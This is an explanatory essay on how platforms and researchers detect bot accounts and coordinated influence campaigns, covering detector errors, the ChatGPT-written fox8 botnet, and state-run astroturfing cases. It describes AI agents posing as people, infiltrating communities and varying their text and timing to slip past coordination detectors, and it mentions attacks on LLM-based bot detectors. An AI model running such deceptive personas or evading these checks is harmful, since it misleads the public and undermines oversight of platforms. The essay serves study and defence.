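If a platform removes most of its fake accounts and then runs the same detector again, real people will make up a larger share of the accounts it flags. A better detector would reduce these errors. For example, if 5% of accounts were fake, a detector that still caught 95% of them but flagged only one real person in a thousand would be wrong about one flagged account in fifty. A platform that instead raises the threshold on its existing detector will flag fewer real people but miss more fakes. The number it misses depends on how much the scores of fakes and real people overlap.

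Botometer's newer score, the "complete automation probability", takes into account the base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that are bots. If an account's features are four times as common among bots as among people, the account has an 80% chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, but only a 41% chance when 15% are. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the ordinary Botometer score in effect assumed that about half of accounts were bots, while the newer score assumed 15%. They object that the 15% figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

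### Where the right answers come from

To train or test a detector, researchers need accounts whose true nature they already know, called ground truth. They had no official list of Twitter's bots, so they made their own. In most cases, the researchers or hired workers looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot. Others used shortcuts, such as buying followers from sellers and labelling them fake, counting accounts that linked to blacklisted sites as bots, or assuming that celebrities were human.

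Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the most widely used of these collections and found 58 papers that used at least one of them. Detectors often scored close to perfect on these collections. The researchers suspected that this was because the collections were easy, not because the detectors were good, so they replaced the detectors with decision trees limited to four yes/no questions in a row. On seven of the ten collections with a published score for comparison, the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best detector's.

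In one popular collection from 2017, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98% of accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project that used Twitter to monitor natural disasters. An automated account had asked people who mentioned an earthquake for more information, and those who answered counted as human. A detector could therefore get a near-perfect score on this collection by learning who had tweeted about earthquakes.

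For a 2020 dataset, the best single test was whether Twitter had verified the account. It was 82% accurate, compared with 87% for the best published detector. The collectors had started from well-known, verified users and automatically labelled every verified account as human. In a dataset of spammers from 2009 and 2010, the account's creation date was especially useful, probably because spam accounts did not survive long, so the collectors caught mostly new ones.

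Such shortcuts fail on other data. Hays and colleagues trained a program on nine of the ten collections, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each collection had been left out once. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of people cleared, so guessing scores 50%. The program scored between 52% and 57% on six of the collections. It did much better on three others, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

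Hays and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a detector on one collection and tested it on each of the others, using only basic counts such as followers and posts. A detector with richer data might perform better, but they think it implausible that a more complex program would. They also expect little benefit from adding more collections made in the same way. A detector needs to be trained on accounts that resemble those it will encounter in use, and public collections don't supply them.

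Some accounts fit neither "bot" nor "human" well. Hays and colleagues mention semi-automated accounts and those of companies or universities. Labels can also be wrong because the people assigning them misunderstand what a bot is. Some accounts in Botometer's training data were labeled "bot" because they had apparently joined "follow trains", in which political activists, all of them human, follow one another to gain followers quickly.

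### The dispute over Botometer

Gallwitz and Kreil argued that Botometer's largest group of "bots" consisted of spam and promotional accounts from Twitter's early years, which the original collectors had called "content polluters" without claiming that they were automated. They also tested Botometer on accounts whose owners were known. In April 2018, 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter scored above the usual threshold for a bot. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans. That same month, Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of dpa, the German news agency. It also rated 61% of the bots in a public catalogue as human.

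Lists of famous people and declared bots may not resemble the accounts in an ordinary study, so Gallwitz and Kreil also examined two published studies that had used Botometer. One had estimated that bots made up 7.1% of the followers of German political parties before the 2017 election campaign and 9.9% during it. Nobody would share the list of accounts, so in May 2019 they downloaded the parties' followers and applied the same threshold. Botometer now rated 51.8% as bots, an implausible fivefold increase. They inspected every 2,500th account on the sorted list by hand, 109 in total, and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was enough to produce a very high score. Others had been inactive for a long time or had shared posts directly from Facebook.

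The second case was a study of tweets about vaccines, whose lead researcher, Adam Dunn, did share his list. It contained almost 198,000 accounts labelled as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132, of which 121 still existed, and found that 116 of those were people or organisations showing no sign of automation. These included a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Uganda and the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. Several others were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal to help a sick golden retriever, which contained the word "vaccinations". The five automated accounts were harmless.

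These checks are strong evidence that most of the flags in both studies were wrong. They are weaker evidence that there were no bots, because Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only accounts that Botometer had flagged, and a bot that imitates a person well could have passed their inspection. Twitter may have removed some of the 11 missing accounts for being fake, but even if all 11 were bots, only 16 of the 132 flags (12%) would have been correct.

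Botometer's developers responded to errors by adding the more cautious score that assumes 15% bots and a warning that scores may be inaccurate for inactive accounts. They also collected about 500 accounts that users had reported as misclassified and made them available for training. They argued that results on new data were poor because different collections contained different types of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, so they redesigned the tool to combine specialised classifiers, one for each type.

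Hays and colleagues tested that argument. They could separate each type of bot from humans with a few questions, at 73% to 100% accuracy. But within a single type, a few questions could also identify which collection a bot came from. The differences between two collections of fake followers therefore had more to do with how they were gathered than with what fake followers are like, and a specialist classifier trained on both still might not recognise a third.

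Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer, two of the five researchers who introduced Botometer in 2016, are more cautious in a later paper with Trokhymovych and other colleagues. They describe the older approach, which relied on profile and network data with basic content analysis, as ineffective against sophisticated bots that use AI. They also warn that detectors can mistake real people for bots, and they oppose using their own models for automatic bans.

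### Accounts run by language models

Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see a credible example of an automated account posing as a person to manipulate opinion. A year later, Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer described something close to it. The Observatory on Social Media's summary, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that wrote posts with ChatGPT, used stolen pictures, replied to one another, and promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news websites. Researchers call the network fox8, after one of those sites. It is the same network of 1,140 accounts that the University of Cambridge cited.

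Yang and Menczer found a network of AI-written accounts because some had published messages that gave them away, such as a chatbot's refusal that mentioned being an AI language model. Once the researchers had the list of accounts, they could also see that the accounts were coordinated, but the leading detectors of AI text could not tell them from human ones. The network became a standard test for later detectors because it is one of the few such collections gathered from real life. However, it is biased toward accounts whose owners failed to filter out the giveaways.

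Trokhymovych and colleagues tried to solve the shortage of ground truth by generating AI messages themselves, as a bot owner would. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 people in 36 Reddit and Telegram communities, in 17 languages. For each message, a language model read some of the person's earlier conversations, summarised their interests and opinions, and wrote a reply in their place in the same thread. Sometimes the model also received the person's responses in similar discussions. The team matched the length of the original message and removed long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the person used them. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages for training a detector.

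They reported results as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI message higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares one of their detectors with two that other researchers had trained on other AI text.

| Detector | Messages like its training data | Single messages from fox8 | Whole accounts from fox8 |
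|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Detector trained on the MultiSocial collection | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The drop from the first column to the second is the same failure on new data that Hays and colleagues found, and it affects the new detector too. The new detector recovers in the last column because it averages the scores of all an account's messages. A single message is only weak evidence, but 20 together were enough for an AUC of about 0.97. This helps against accounts that post a lot, but not against a new account's first comment or an account that only votes.

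Longer messages were easier to classify. The best detector reached 0.99 for messages over 150 characters and 0.92 for those under 50. Messages were harder to catch if they came from the larger of two AI models or the model had seen the person's earlier replies. The detector's AUC was at least 0.93 in sixteen languages but only 0.73 in Chinese.

The Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, so language models cannot have written them, which makes them unusually reliable examples of human text. The Telegram messages are recent and may include some AI writing. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 accounts were relatively easy to spot and predate today's models, so a detector that does well on them may struggle with newer bots. The AUC of 0.989 also does not show how many real users a platform would flag, because that depends on the threshold it chooses.

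TRACE-Bot combines more kinds of evidence. One part uses GPT-2, an older language model, to process the profile text. Another processes the numerical profile data, the compressed string of Os, Rs and Ps, and the results of two AI-text detectors run on the account's posts. A final step combines the outputs of both parts to classify the account. Wang and colleagues reported 98.46% accuracy on fox8 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset whose bots came from a simulation.

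The training and test accounts came from the same collections in both cases, so these figures don't show how TRACE-Bot would perform on bots from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' own experiments give reason to doubt that it would do as well. When they kept only the profile data and removed the evidence about posts and habits, accuracy stayed at 98.46% on fox8 and rose to 99% on BotSim-24. When they removed only the profile data, accuracy dropped to 93% on fox8 and 78% on BotSim-24. The human accounts in fox8 came from four older datasets, including one of tweets about the 2018 US elections and the one that held Botometer's reported errors. TRACE-Bot may therefore have learned to distinguish accounts gathered in different years for different purposes.

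Even if the accuracy held up, many flagged accounts would belong to real people, because real people far outnumber fakes. The published percentages imply that TRACE-Bot caught 225 of 228 fox8 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people, or 1.75%. On a platform of 100 million accounts with 5% fakes, it would wrongly flag nearly 1.7 million people, about a quarter of all the accounts it flagged. Because the test included only 228 people, the true rate of wrongly flagged people could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to more than 4%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they covered only English-language content on Twitter and did not thoroughly test older types of bot.

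Other recent detectors ask a language model to judge an account. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) reports that deliberate attacks cut the accuracy of such detectors by up to 48%. The paper's own defence kept accuracy at about 86% but wrongly flagged about 13% of people. The tests used 2,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. On the imaginary platform, flagging 13% of people would mean wrongly flagging more than 12 million of them to find at most 5 million fakes.

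### How well people do

Human review may not make up for unreliable software. Hays and colleagues found no robust evidence that people are good at spotting bots, though many of the labels in the training data rest on the assumption that they are. Human labellers often agree with one another, but this may be because they share the same wrong idea of what a bot looks like. Experiments cited by Hays and colleagues and by Gallwitz and Kreil found that people tend to see an account as a bot if they disagree with its opinions, so users' suspicions are least reliable in political arguments.

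Gallwitz and Kreil think that labellers also rely on weak clues, such as a missing picture, digits in the user name or many retweets, and that news reports about armies of bots lead them to expect far too many. In their own, more careful inspection, Gallwitz and Kreil examined when accounts posted and which apps they used, and searched LinkedIn, Facebook and employers' websites for the owners. This identified doctors and economists whom Botometer had misclassified as bots, but no platform could do it for millions of accounts, and it works best for people who use their real names.

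AI writing removes some of the remaining clues. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke (2025), which used excerpts from German theses, as evidence that AI text is now hard for people and machines to tell from human text. A thesis excerpt is much longer than a typical comment. None of these tests measures how often a user scrolling through a comment thread would recognise a current AI agent account, but that user has less text, time and information than the people tested.

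### X's suspensions in March and April 2026

X provides a recent example of what errors look like to users. Around 12 March 2026, people on X and Reddit began to complain that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors". Many said they had only liked posts, reposted or scrolled as usual. According to PiunikaWeb, some reported that X rejected their appeals within seconds, and others received emails saying their accounts had been restored when they had not. The complaints came from several countries, and users in Japan called the suspensions the "spring BAN wave", according to *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* on Roboin, a Japanese web developer's blog.

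Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged a group of accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them. Neither PiunikaWeb nor Roboin reported how many accounts were involved, so the remaining 1% could be a handful or many thousands. X's private data did not prevent this mistake, although a bug is a different problem from a detector that works as designed and still misjudges people.

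A second wave began around 3 April. Users suddenly lost followers even when their own accounts were safe, which usually means that X is suspending the followers. Roboin's *A ban wave is occurring on X* (2026) suggested that X was removing foreign spammers who targeted Japanese users, because Bier had said in late March that Japan had more reply spam than any other country. X did not confirm the cause. On 9 April, Bier said that X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Social Media Today.

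That is about 300,000 a day, but X had told the UK Parliament that it suspended around 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, which is more than 2 million a day. The two figures probably count different things. Many of the 800 million may have been new accounts that X stopped soon after registration, while the April wave reached accounts that people had used for years.

Justin Diego, a celebrity news influencer, had a private second account that he used to like and bookmark pornography but never to post. X suspended it in April. WIRED's *X’s Big Bot Purge Wiped Out a Lot of People’s Secret Porn Feeds* collected similar complaints, including one from a user whose account was six years old, and the reporter's own second account disappeared the same weekend. X did not answer WIRED's questions, and nobody outside the company knows how many real bots it removed.

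Accounts like Diego's are hard to judge from the outside. They have no posts to analyse, often no real name or picture, and a history made up mostly of likes. A rented account that delivers likes for a panel looks the same. X's rules allow such second accounts, and Diego ran his by hand. X's detectors may have checked whether somebody was tapping on the screen, but this did not protect his account.

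Suspended users also have few remedies. X forbids them from opening a new account to get around a suspension, and may suspend other accounts it believes belong to the same person. A person X mistakes for a bot can therefore lose both her main account and her private one. Nobody has published X's error rate, but if one in a thousand of its 2024 suspensions had been a mistake, 800,000 accounts would have been wrongly suspended.

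## Why a hidden campaign is hard to identify

Even if X knew which of its accounts were bots, it would still miss many campaigns, because people run many of the accounts involved. A publicity firm's staff may pose as fifty invented residents, or a student may take money to leave admiring comments under her own name. Astroturfing hides the organiser, and an account's profile and habits may contain no trace of one. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, argue that bot detection is the wrong tool because many bots belong to no campaign and many campaign accounts are run by people. They recommend comparing accounts with one another to find the coordinated messages that a campaign has to send out.

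### How coordination detection works

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) says that most of these methods assume genuine users act independently, so their behaviour should be only slightly similar. Researchers look for groups whose behaviour is more similar than that, usually in four steps.

Researchers looking for a hidden campaign begin by choosing a trace, meaning an action two accounts can have in common. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* uses five: sharing the same links, hashtags or text, reposting the same posts, and reposting unusually fast. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) also compared account identities, images and the order of hashtags, in case studies that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation.

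Next they measure how similar each pair of accounts is. For links, a common formula (cosine similarity) is:

similarity = links in common ÷ √(links A shared × links B shared)

If two accounts each shared eight links and six were the same, the similarity is 6 ÷ √(8 × 8), or 0.75. If one of them had shared fifty links, six in common would give only 6 ÷ √(8 × 50), or 0.3, because a busy account will overlap with many others. Researchers often give rare links more weight, since two people who share an obscure blog have more in common than two who share a national newspaper's front page.

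Researchers link similar accounts into a network and remove links that fall below a similarity threshold. They treat the groups that remain as suspects. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), for example, compared texts posted within a day of each other and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. Its strictest version also removed accounts that were not central to the network, to avoid flagging legitimate users.

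Which accounts count as coordinated depends largely on the choice of threshold. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) criticises earlier work for using an arbitrary threshold and instead looks for communities at many levels of coordination. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) tries many combinations of thresholds, uses the density of the remaining groups as a sign of coordination, and tests the method on known accounts from 26 campaigns alongside ordinary users.

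Another approach is to calculate how much similarity chance alone would produce. If two people each picked ten links at random from a thousand, they would have five or more in common less than once in 100 million tries. But 100,000 accounts form 5 billion pairs, so nearly 40 pairs would overlap that much by luck. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) proposes a statistical baseline of this kind and combines evidence from several traces. Real users share more links than chance predicts, though, because many follow the same clubs, newspapers and causes.

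### Activists, fans and newsrooms

Suppose a researcher looks for coordination in posts about a city council's upcoming vote on a new stadium and finds four groups.

| Group | What it does | Why its accounts look alike | Hidden organiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity firm | Fifty invented residents share a favourable article | Staff paste the same sentence into each account | Yes |
| Tenants' association | Three hundred members object to the plan | They copied the wording from a public newsletter | No |
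| Football fans | Two thousand fans repost the club's announcement within a minute | Their phones all showed the same notification | No |
| Local newspaper | Twelve accounts post every headline | Scheduling software publishes to all of them at once | No |

The newspaper's accounts will have a similarity close to 1. If the firm's staff share a few unrelated links from each account, the firm's accounts will have a lower similarity, so a stricter threshold would exclude the firm before the newspaper. Posting during office hours doesn't distinguish them either, because journalists and publicity staff both work then. The researcher can recognise the newspaper by its name and may find the newsletter online. But a group with no public explanation could be an astroturfing campaign or some friends in a private chat.

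*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* reports that studies of real elections have found ordinary political participation alongside suspicious groups. It also reports that comparing a group with suitable controls can change the conclusion about whether the group was coordinated.

### South Korea's intelligence service

The best evidence about hidden campaigns comes from cases where someone obtained the organiser's own records. Days before South Korea's presidential election in December 2012, an opposition congressman found an agent of the country's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service, in an office used for a Twitter campaign. She locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors still recovered emails that listed accounts, their passwords and the agents in charge of them. The court papers listed 1,008 account names for 716 accounts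 that the agency had used to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye.

Keller and colleagues found 702 of these accounts in an archive containing a tenth of all tweets. The accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and much less at weekends, when ordinary Korean users were most active. About 45,000 of their roughly 100,000 original tweets appeared on more than one of the accounts, and more than half of the repeats came in the same second.

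According to court records, the agents attended a daily meeting, went to internet cafes to hide their location, and reported how many tweets they had sent and followers they had gained. They were careless because they had a reason to produce many posts but little reason to invent convincing personas. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. An employer who can count the work but not easily judge its quality gets a lot of poor work. Keller and colleagues expect the same weakness in any campaign that relies on hired staff.

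The researchers then used the patterns to look for accounts missing from the court's list and found 834 (the paper's introduction says 921). When they checked, about 40% of a random sample of Korean accounts were still active, compared with fewer than 10% of the suspects. That is consistent with an agency hurriedly shutting down its accounts after the discovery. But the evidence is indirect. Most of the suspects came from one group of 730 accounts that had posted identical tweets, and only 68 of those were on the court's list.

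The list also let the researchers interpret the other groups. When they inspected groups with no known agency account, they found bots posting about unrelated subjects and people using stock phrases such as "please follow me back". Without the list, they would have had to work out by hand which group belonged to a spy agency.

### The same test on 46 campaigns

Twitter began publishing the tweets of campaigns it had removed in October 2018. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) added the Korean case to assemble a set of 46 campaigns. They linked two accounts if both posted the same original message within a minute, or if they reposted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. In the campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, this rule caught 74% of the accounts on average.

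One detection method caught more than 80% of the accounts in the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed at Americans, and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users. The test was demanding because those users lived in the United States and tweeted about as often as the campaign's accounts. In a harder version, they also used the same hashtags. But campaign accounts are rare, so wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary users across a whole platform would still catch many more ordinary people than campaign accounts.

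The researchers also tested a genuine campaign, in which Germans posted personal messages under a hashtag to encourage covid-19 vaccination. Its accounts were about as coordinated as random users, so the rule can avoid flagging activists who write in their own words. It might still flag the tenants who copied their newsletter. Using reposts of known campaign accounts as the trace produced the most false positives, since anybody can independently repost something interesting.

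Twitter may have discovered some of these campaigns with a similar method, which would make them unusually easy to detect. Schoch and colleagues could not rule this out because Twitter kept its methods secret. This problem doesn't affect the Korean accounts, which prosecutors identified from agents' computers. But campaigns that Twitter never noticed are missing from the data.

### China's government commenters

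In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts that people had sent to the office as proof of their work. Critics call such writers the "50 cent party", after a rumour that the government pays them half a yuan per comment, but the researchers found no evidence of payment per post. More than 200 government agencies had supplied 99.3% of the posts, and a person seemed to have written each post.

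The archive contained 498 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform like Twitter. King and colleagues classed 59% of them as ordinary accounts, which as far as they could tell belonged to real people who also posted about their children, sports teams and pop stars. The other 41% were used almost entirely for government posts. To find more commenters elsewhere in China, the researchers searched for accounts that had interacted with a county government's page and had ten or fewer followers. That rule finds the special-purpose accounts but misses the ordinary ones, where an outsider can't tell whether someone is praising revolutionary martyrs on instruction or out of admiration.

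King and colleagues checked their predictions by messaging account owners and asking, in flattering terms, whether they had experience guiding public opinion online. Of the owners they had predicted to be government commenters, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commenters from the archive and 19% of a comparison group. The similarity of the first two figures is good evidence that the predictions were mostly right.

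Chinese internet users were bad at identifying members of the 50 cent party, who covertly post for the government. The people they accused included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian and a marketing executive. Among posts by the accused, 65% taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, which the real commenters almost never did. About 80% of the real commenters' leaked posts were cheerleading, and they often came in bursts. One burst of 1,100 posts followed riots in Xinjiang and discussed subjects like local economic development.

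King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. They extrapolated from Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people, by assuming that other places produced posts at a similar rate per internet user. The national estimate could therefore be far off, even though the evidence about Zhanggong itself is strong.

### The net neutrality comments

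In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging companies extra for speed. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of the fake comments in support of repeal.

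The New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) opens with a comment submitted under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Anyone could have found that it was fake by checking the name, but finding out who had paid for it took a legal investigation that obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices.

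The broadband companies hired marketing firms to collect supporters, and some of those firms reused people's names without permission. Investigators found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). A chain of contractors can therefore hide an organiser from the public and the contractors' methods from the organiser.

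The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that about 7.7 million of the fake ones apparently came from one college student in California. A large number of fake comments is therefore weak evidence of how many people or how much money is behind them.

### What AI agents change

Farrell and Schneier point out in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the net neutrality scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI can produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. The Korean campaign was easy to trace for a similar reason. Its agents weren't rewarded for the time it took to invent a convincing person, so they pasted the same text everywhere. A language model can vary the wording and keep up months of small talk about football or gardening for every account at very little cost. Software can also post outside working hours.

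In the stadium example, the publicity firm could replace its staff with fifty AI agents. Each agent would have its own history, use its own words to object or agree, and post at its own time of day without sharing a link. The firm's accounts would then no longer appear in the researcher's network, leaving only the tenants, the fans and the newspaper.

A hidden campaign may still leave traces. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers who introduced Botometer, wrote in an article republished by Stuff in February 2026 that agents with a common goal often reveal patterns in their timing, their movement through a network and the way their stories develop. Keller and colleagues had earlier suggested that even perfect imitations of people might look coordinated because one person ultimately directs them. A campaign must eventually push its message, so fifty accounts with different interests may all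 start posting about the stadium in the same week. But real residents will do that too when the council announces a vote, and a detector would have to distinguish them from the campaign's accounts.

### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of cooperating AI agents in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. Generative tools can already increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible, and they can cheaply write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people. Agents that also imitate how people behave in groups could influence whole populations. Schroeder and colleagues add that the eventual impact is not predetermined.

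Menczer, a co-author, explains that many agents could achieve more than a single agent because people tend to believe something if everyone around them seems to be saying it. Many apparently independent voices can therefore make an extreme idea look mainstream even after someone has debunked its individual claims. His team simulated fake accounts trying to influence an online community and found that infiltration, in which the accounts first become part of the community, was by far the most effective tactic. However, simulated users may be easier to influence than real ones.

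The counter-argument is that campaigns have mainly lacked an audience, not text. South Korea's agency had professional staff who knew local politics, and few voters at the time suspected that anybody was manipulating Twitter. Even so, Keller and colleagues found that the known and suspected accounts together produced little more than 1% of original Korean-language tweets in their archive. About 40% of the known accounts' reposts came from within the campaign. Many accounts had been built from scratch and had no reputation, so few ordinary users paid attention. The researchers found no sign that the campaign had shifted the wider discussion, though they could not measure its effect on votes.

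AI agents could overcome this obstacle through infiltration if they can earn real followers by holding conversations. Menczer says the fox8 network, a group of accounts with AI-written posts that promoted cryptocurrency sites, gained a significant number of followers by getting Twitter's recommendation software to spread its posts.

The evidence from recent campaigns is mixed. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes operations the company removed from Facebook and Instagram, mainly in the first half of the year. All the influence networks it discusses used generative AI in some way. The table shows six of them.

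| Where the network came from | Main audience | Facebook page followers | Instagram followers | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, with likely Russian clients | France and seven African countries | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israel, for hire | France, Britain, Iran and others | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Iran | United States | None reported | 79,400 | None reported |
| Russia | Hungary | 15,200 | None reported | $1,400 |
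| Ukraine and Bulgaria | United States and Europe | None reported | 500 | None reported |
| Russia | Western countries, mainly France | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

The Russian network in the last row had the most elaborate AI personas. It invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and gave its fake analysts matching photographs, biographies and videos, but it attracted about 400 followers. The Israeli network had the largest Instagram following. It used clusters of automated accounts to post relevant AI-generated comments under its main accounts' posts, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". Meta did not report how many followers were real or how many people saw the posts, so we can't tell from these figures how much influence any network had.

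Meta says that behaviour, technical evidence and network analysis still expose such campaigns, and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous agents extensively. Menczer thinks swarm tactics are probably already in use. Both could be right, because a swarm that Meta failed to detect would be missing from its report.

Academic studies can also miss sophisticated campaigns. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that coordinated accounts relied on copied text and concentrated reposting. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026, but it searched specifically for identical or nearly identical text. These findings show that crude campaigns remain very common, but they provide little evidence of how many sophisticated ones exist.

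### What X and OpenAI have reported

In August 2026, X announced it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts and suspected a Chinese operation. About 200 of the accounts had posted about American data centres, claiming that they raised household electricity bills and strained the grid. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details about the operators, their links to China, how many people saw the posts, or what the other accounts were doing.

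X acknowledged that the debate over data centres was legitimate, and many of the concerns rest on real data. Its announcement supports the claim that somebody tried to amplify opposition to data centres, but provides no evidence that the opposition itself was artificial. X's owner, Elon Musk, also builds AI data centres, which is another reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

OpenAI can see what the operators of such campaigns ask its chatbot to write. In June 2026 it reported a similar effort, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese, often asked for English text, and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around restrictions on access from mainland China. A reader of the English posts would have seen none of this. Information from OpenAI also led Meta to the fake Burke Institute. But operators who run an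 open AI model on their own computers leave no such records with an AI company.

### What outside researchers can still see

Outsiders cannot easily check these company reports. Menczer writes that X ended free academic access to its data after his team found fox8 in 2023, and that researchers no longer have the platform data they need to detect and monitor manipulation. He also says the Trump administration has cut funding for such research and dismantled federal programmes against hostile campaigns. Some large-scale work continues, such as *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, which covers 495 million posts, but fewer teams can do it or repeat one another's results.

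Access to data matters most when evidence about an organiser emerges years later. Keller and colleagues could use the Korean court's list only because the University of Wisconsin–Madison had saved a sample of tweets in 2012. By the time they studied the campaign, almost all of the known accounts had been deleted, suspended or abandoned. The researchers warn that if platforms permanently erase the posts of accounts involved in a campaign, academics and prosecutors cannot investigate properly when new documents appear.

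The European Union has restored some access through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, the law that regulates large online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that platforms do not publish. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

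This second route could provide evidence that public posts lack, but a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The research must also concern risks within the EU, so a team studying a campaign aimed only at Japanese voters would struggle to qualify. The legal right does not guarantee that platforms will cooperate, and the European Commission has already penalised X partly for obstructing researchers.

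## How much activity on social platforms is inauthentic

Because outsiders can see so little, most estimates of fake activity come from the platforms, from companies that sell detection software, or from academics working with old Twitter data. Estimates for the same platform range from under 5% to 25%, partly because detectors make errors and partly because people use the same word for different measurements.

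The formula for prevalence is:

prevalence = inauthentic items in the total ÷ all items in the total

The inauthentic share of activity can be measured in registered accounts, active accounts, posts, replies or views. A figure means little unless the source states what was counted, over what period, and how it defined and tested for "inauthentic". Everything counted in the numerator must also be counted in the denominator. Dividing the accounts a company removed last year by the accounts active today breaks this rule and can give a result above 100%.

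### One platform, several correct answers

Suppose a platform has 500 million registered accounts, of which 100 million are active on a typical day. Five million of the active accounts are fake. The fake accounts post an average of 3.8 times a day and real users 0.8 times, because many people only read. During the week of a televised debate, the fake accounts also concentrate in the replies to the two candidates' posts.

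| Items | Inauthentic | All | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 60 million | 500 million | 12% |
| Accounts active in a day | 5 million | 100 million | 5% |
| Posts in a day | 19 million | 95 million | 20% |
| Replies to the candidates in debate week | 50,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Views of posts in a day | 190 million | 9.5 billion | 2% |

The company can report 5% inauthentic activity to advertisers, an academic who samples posts can report 20%, and a firm that studies the debate can report 25%, and all three are correct. Only about 2% of the posts a user sees while scrolling are fake, because each fake post gets about 10 views and each real one more than 100. An advertiser would care most about the 5% figure, and a candidate reading her replies would care most about the 25%.

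Meta's *Prevalence* defines the prevalence of harmful content as a share of views, but the prevalence of fake accounts as a share of active accounts. The account measure counts every active fake account equally, including one that nobody ever sees. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 were of adult nudity. Fake accounts are about 5% of daily users, but the two percentages don't show that users encounter fake accounts nearly seventy times as often as nudity.

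Estimates also depend on what counts as "inauthentic." According to Opportimes' *Facebook*, Meta estimated that in the last quarter of 2022, fake accounts made up 4–5% of Facebook's monthly active users and duplicate accounts, meaning people's second profiles, about 11%. Added together, these give about 16% as the share of accounts that do not represent a separate person. The smaller figure is a better measure of deception, although it includes pets' profiles. Moore notes that estimates of the share of Donald Trump's Twitter followers that were false ranged from 3% to more than 60%. The highest estimate counted inactive accounts and "propaganda" as well as bots and spam.

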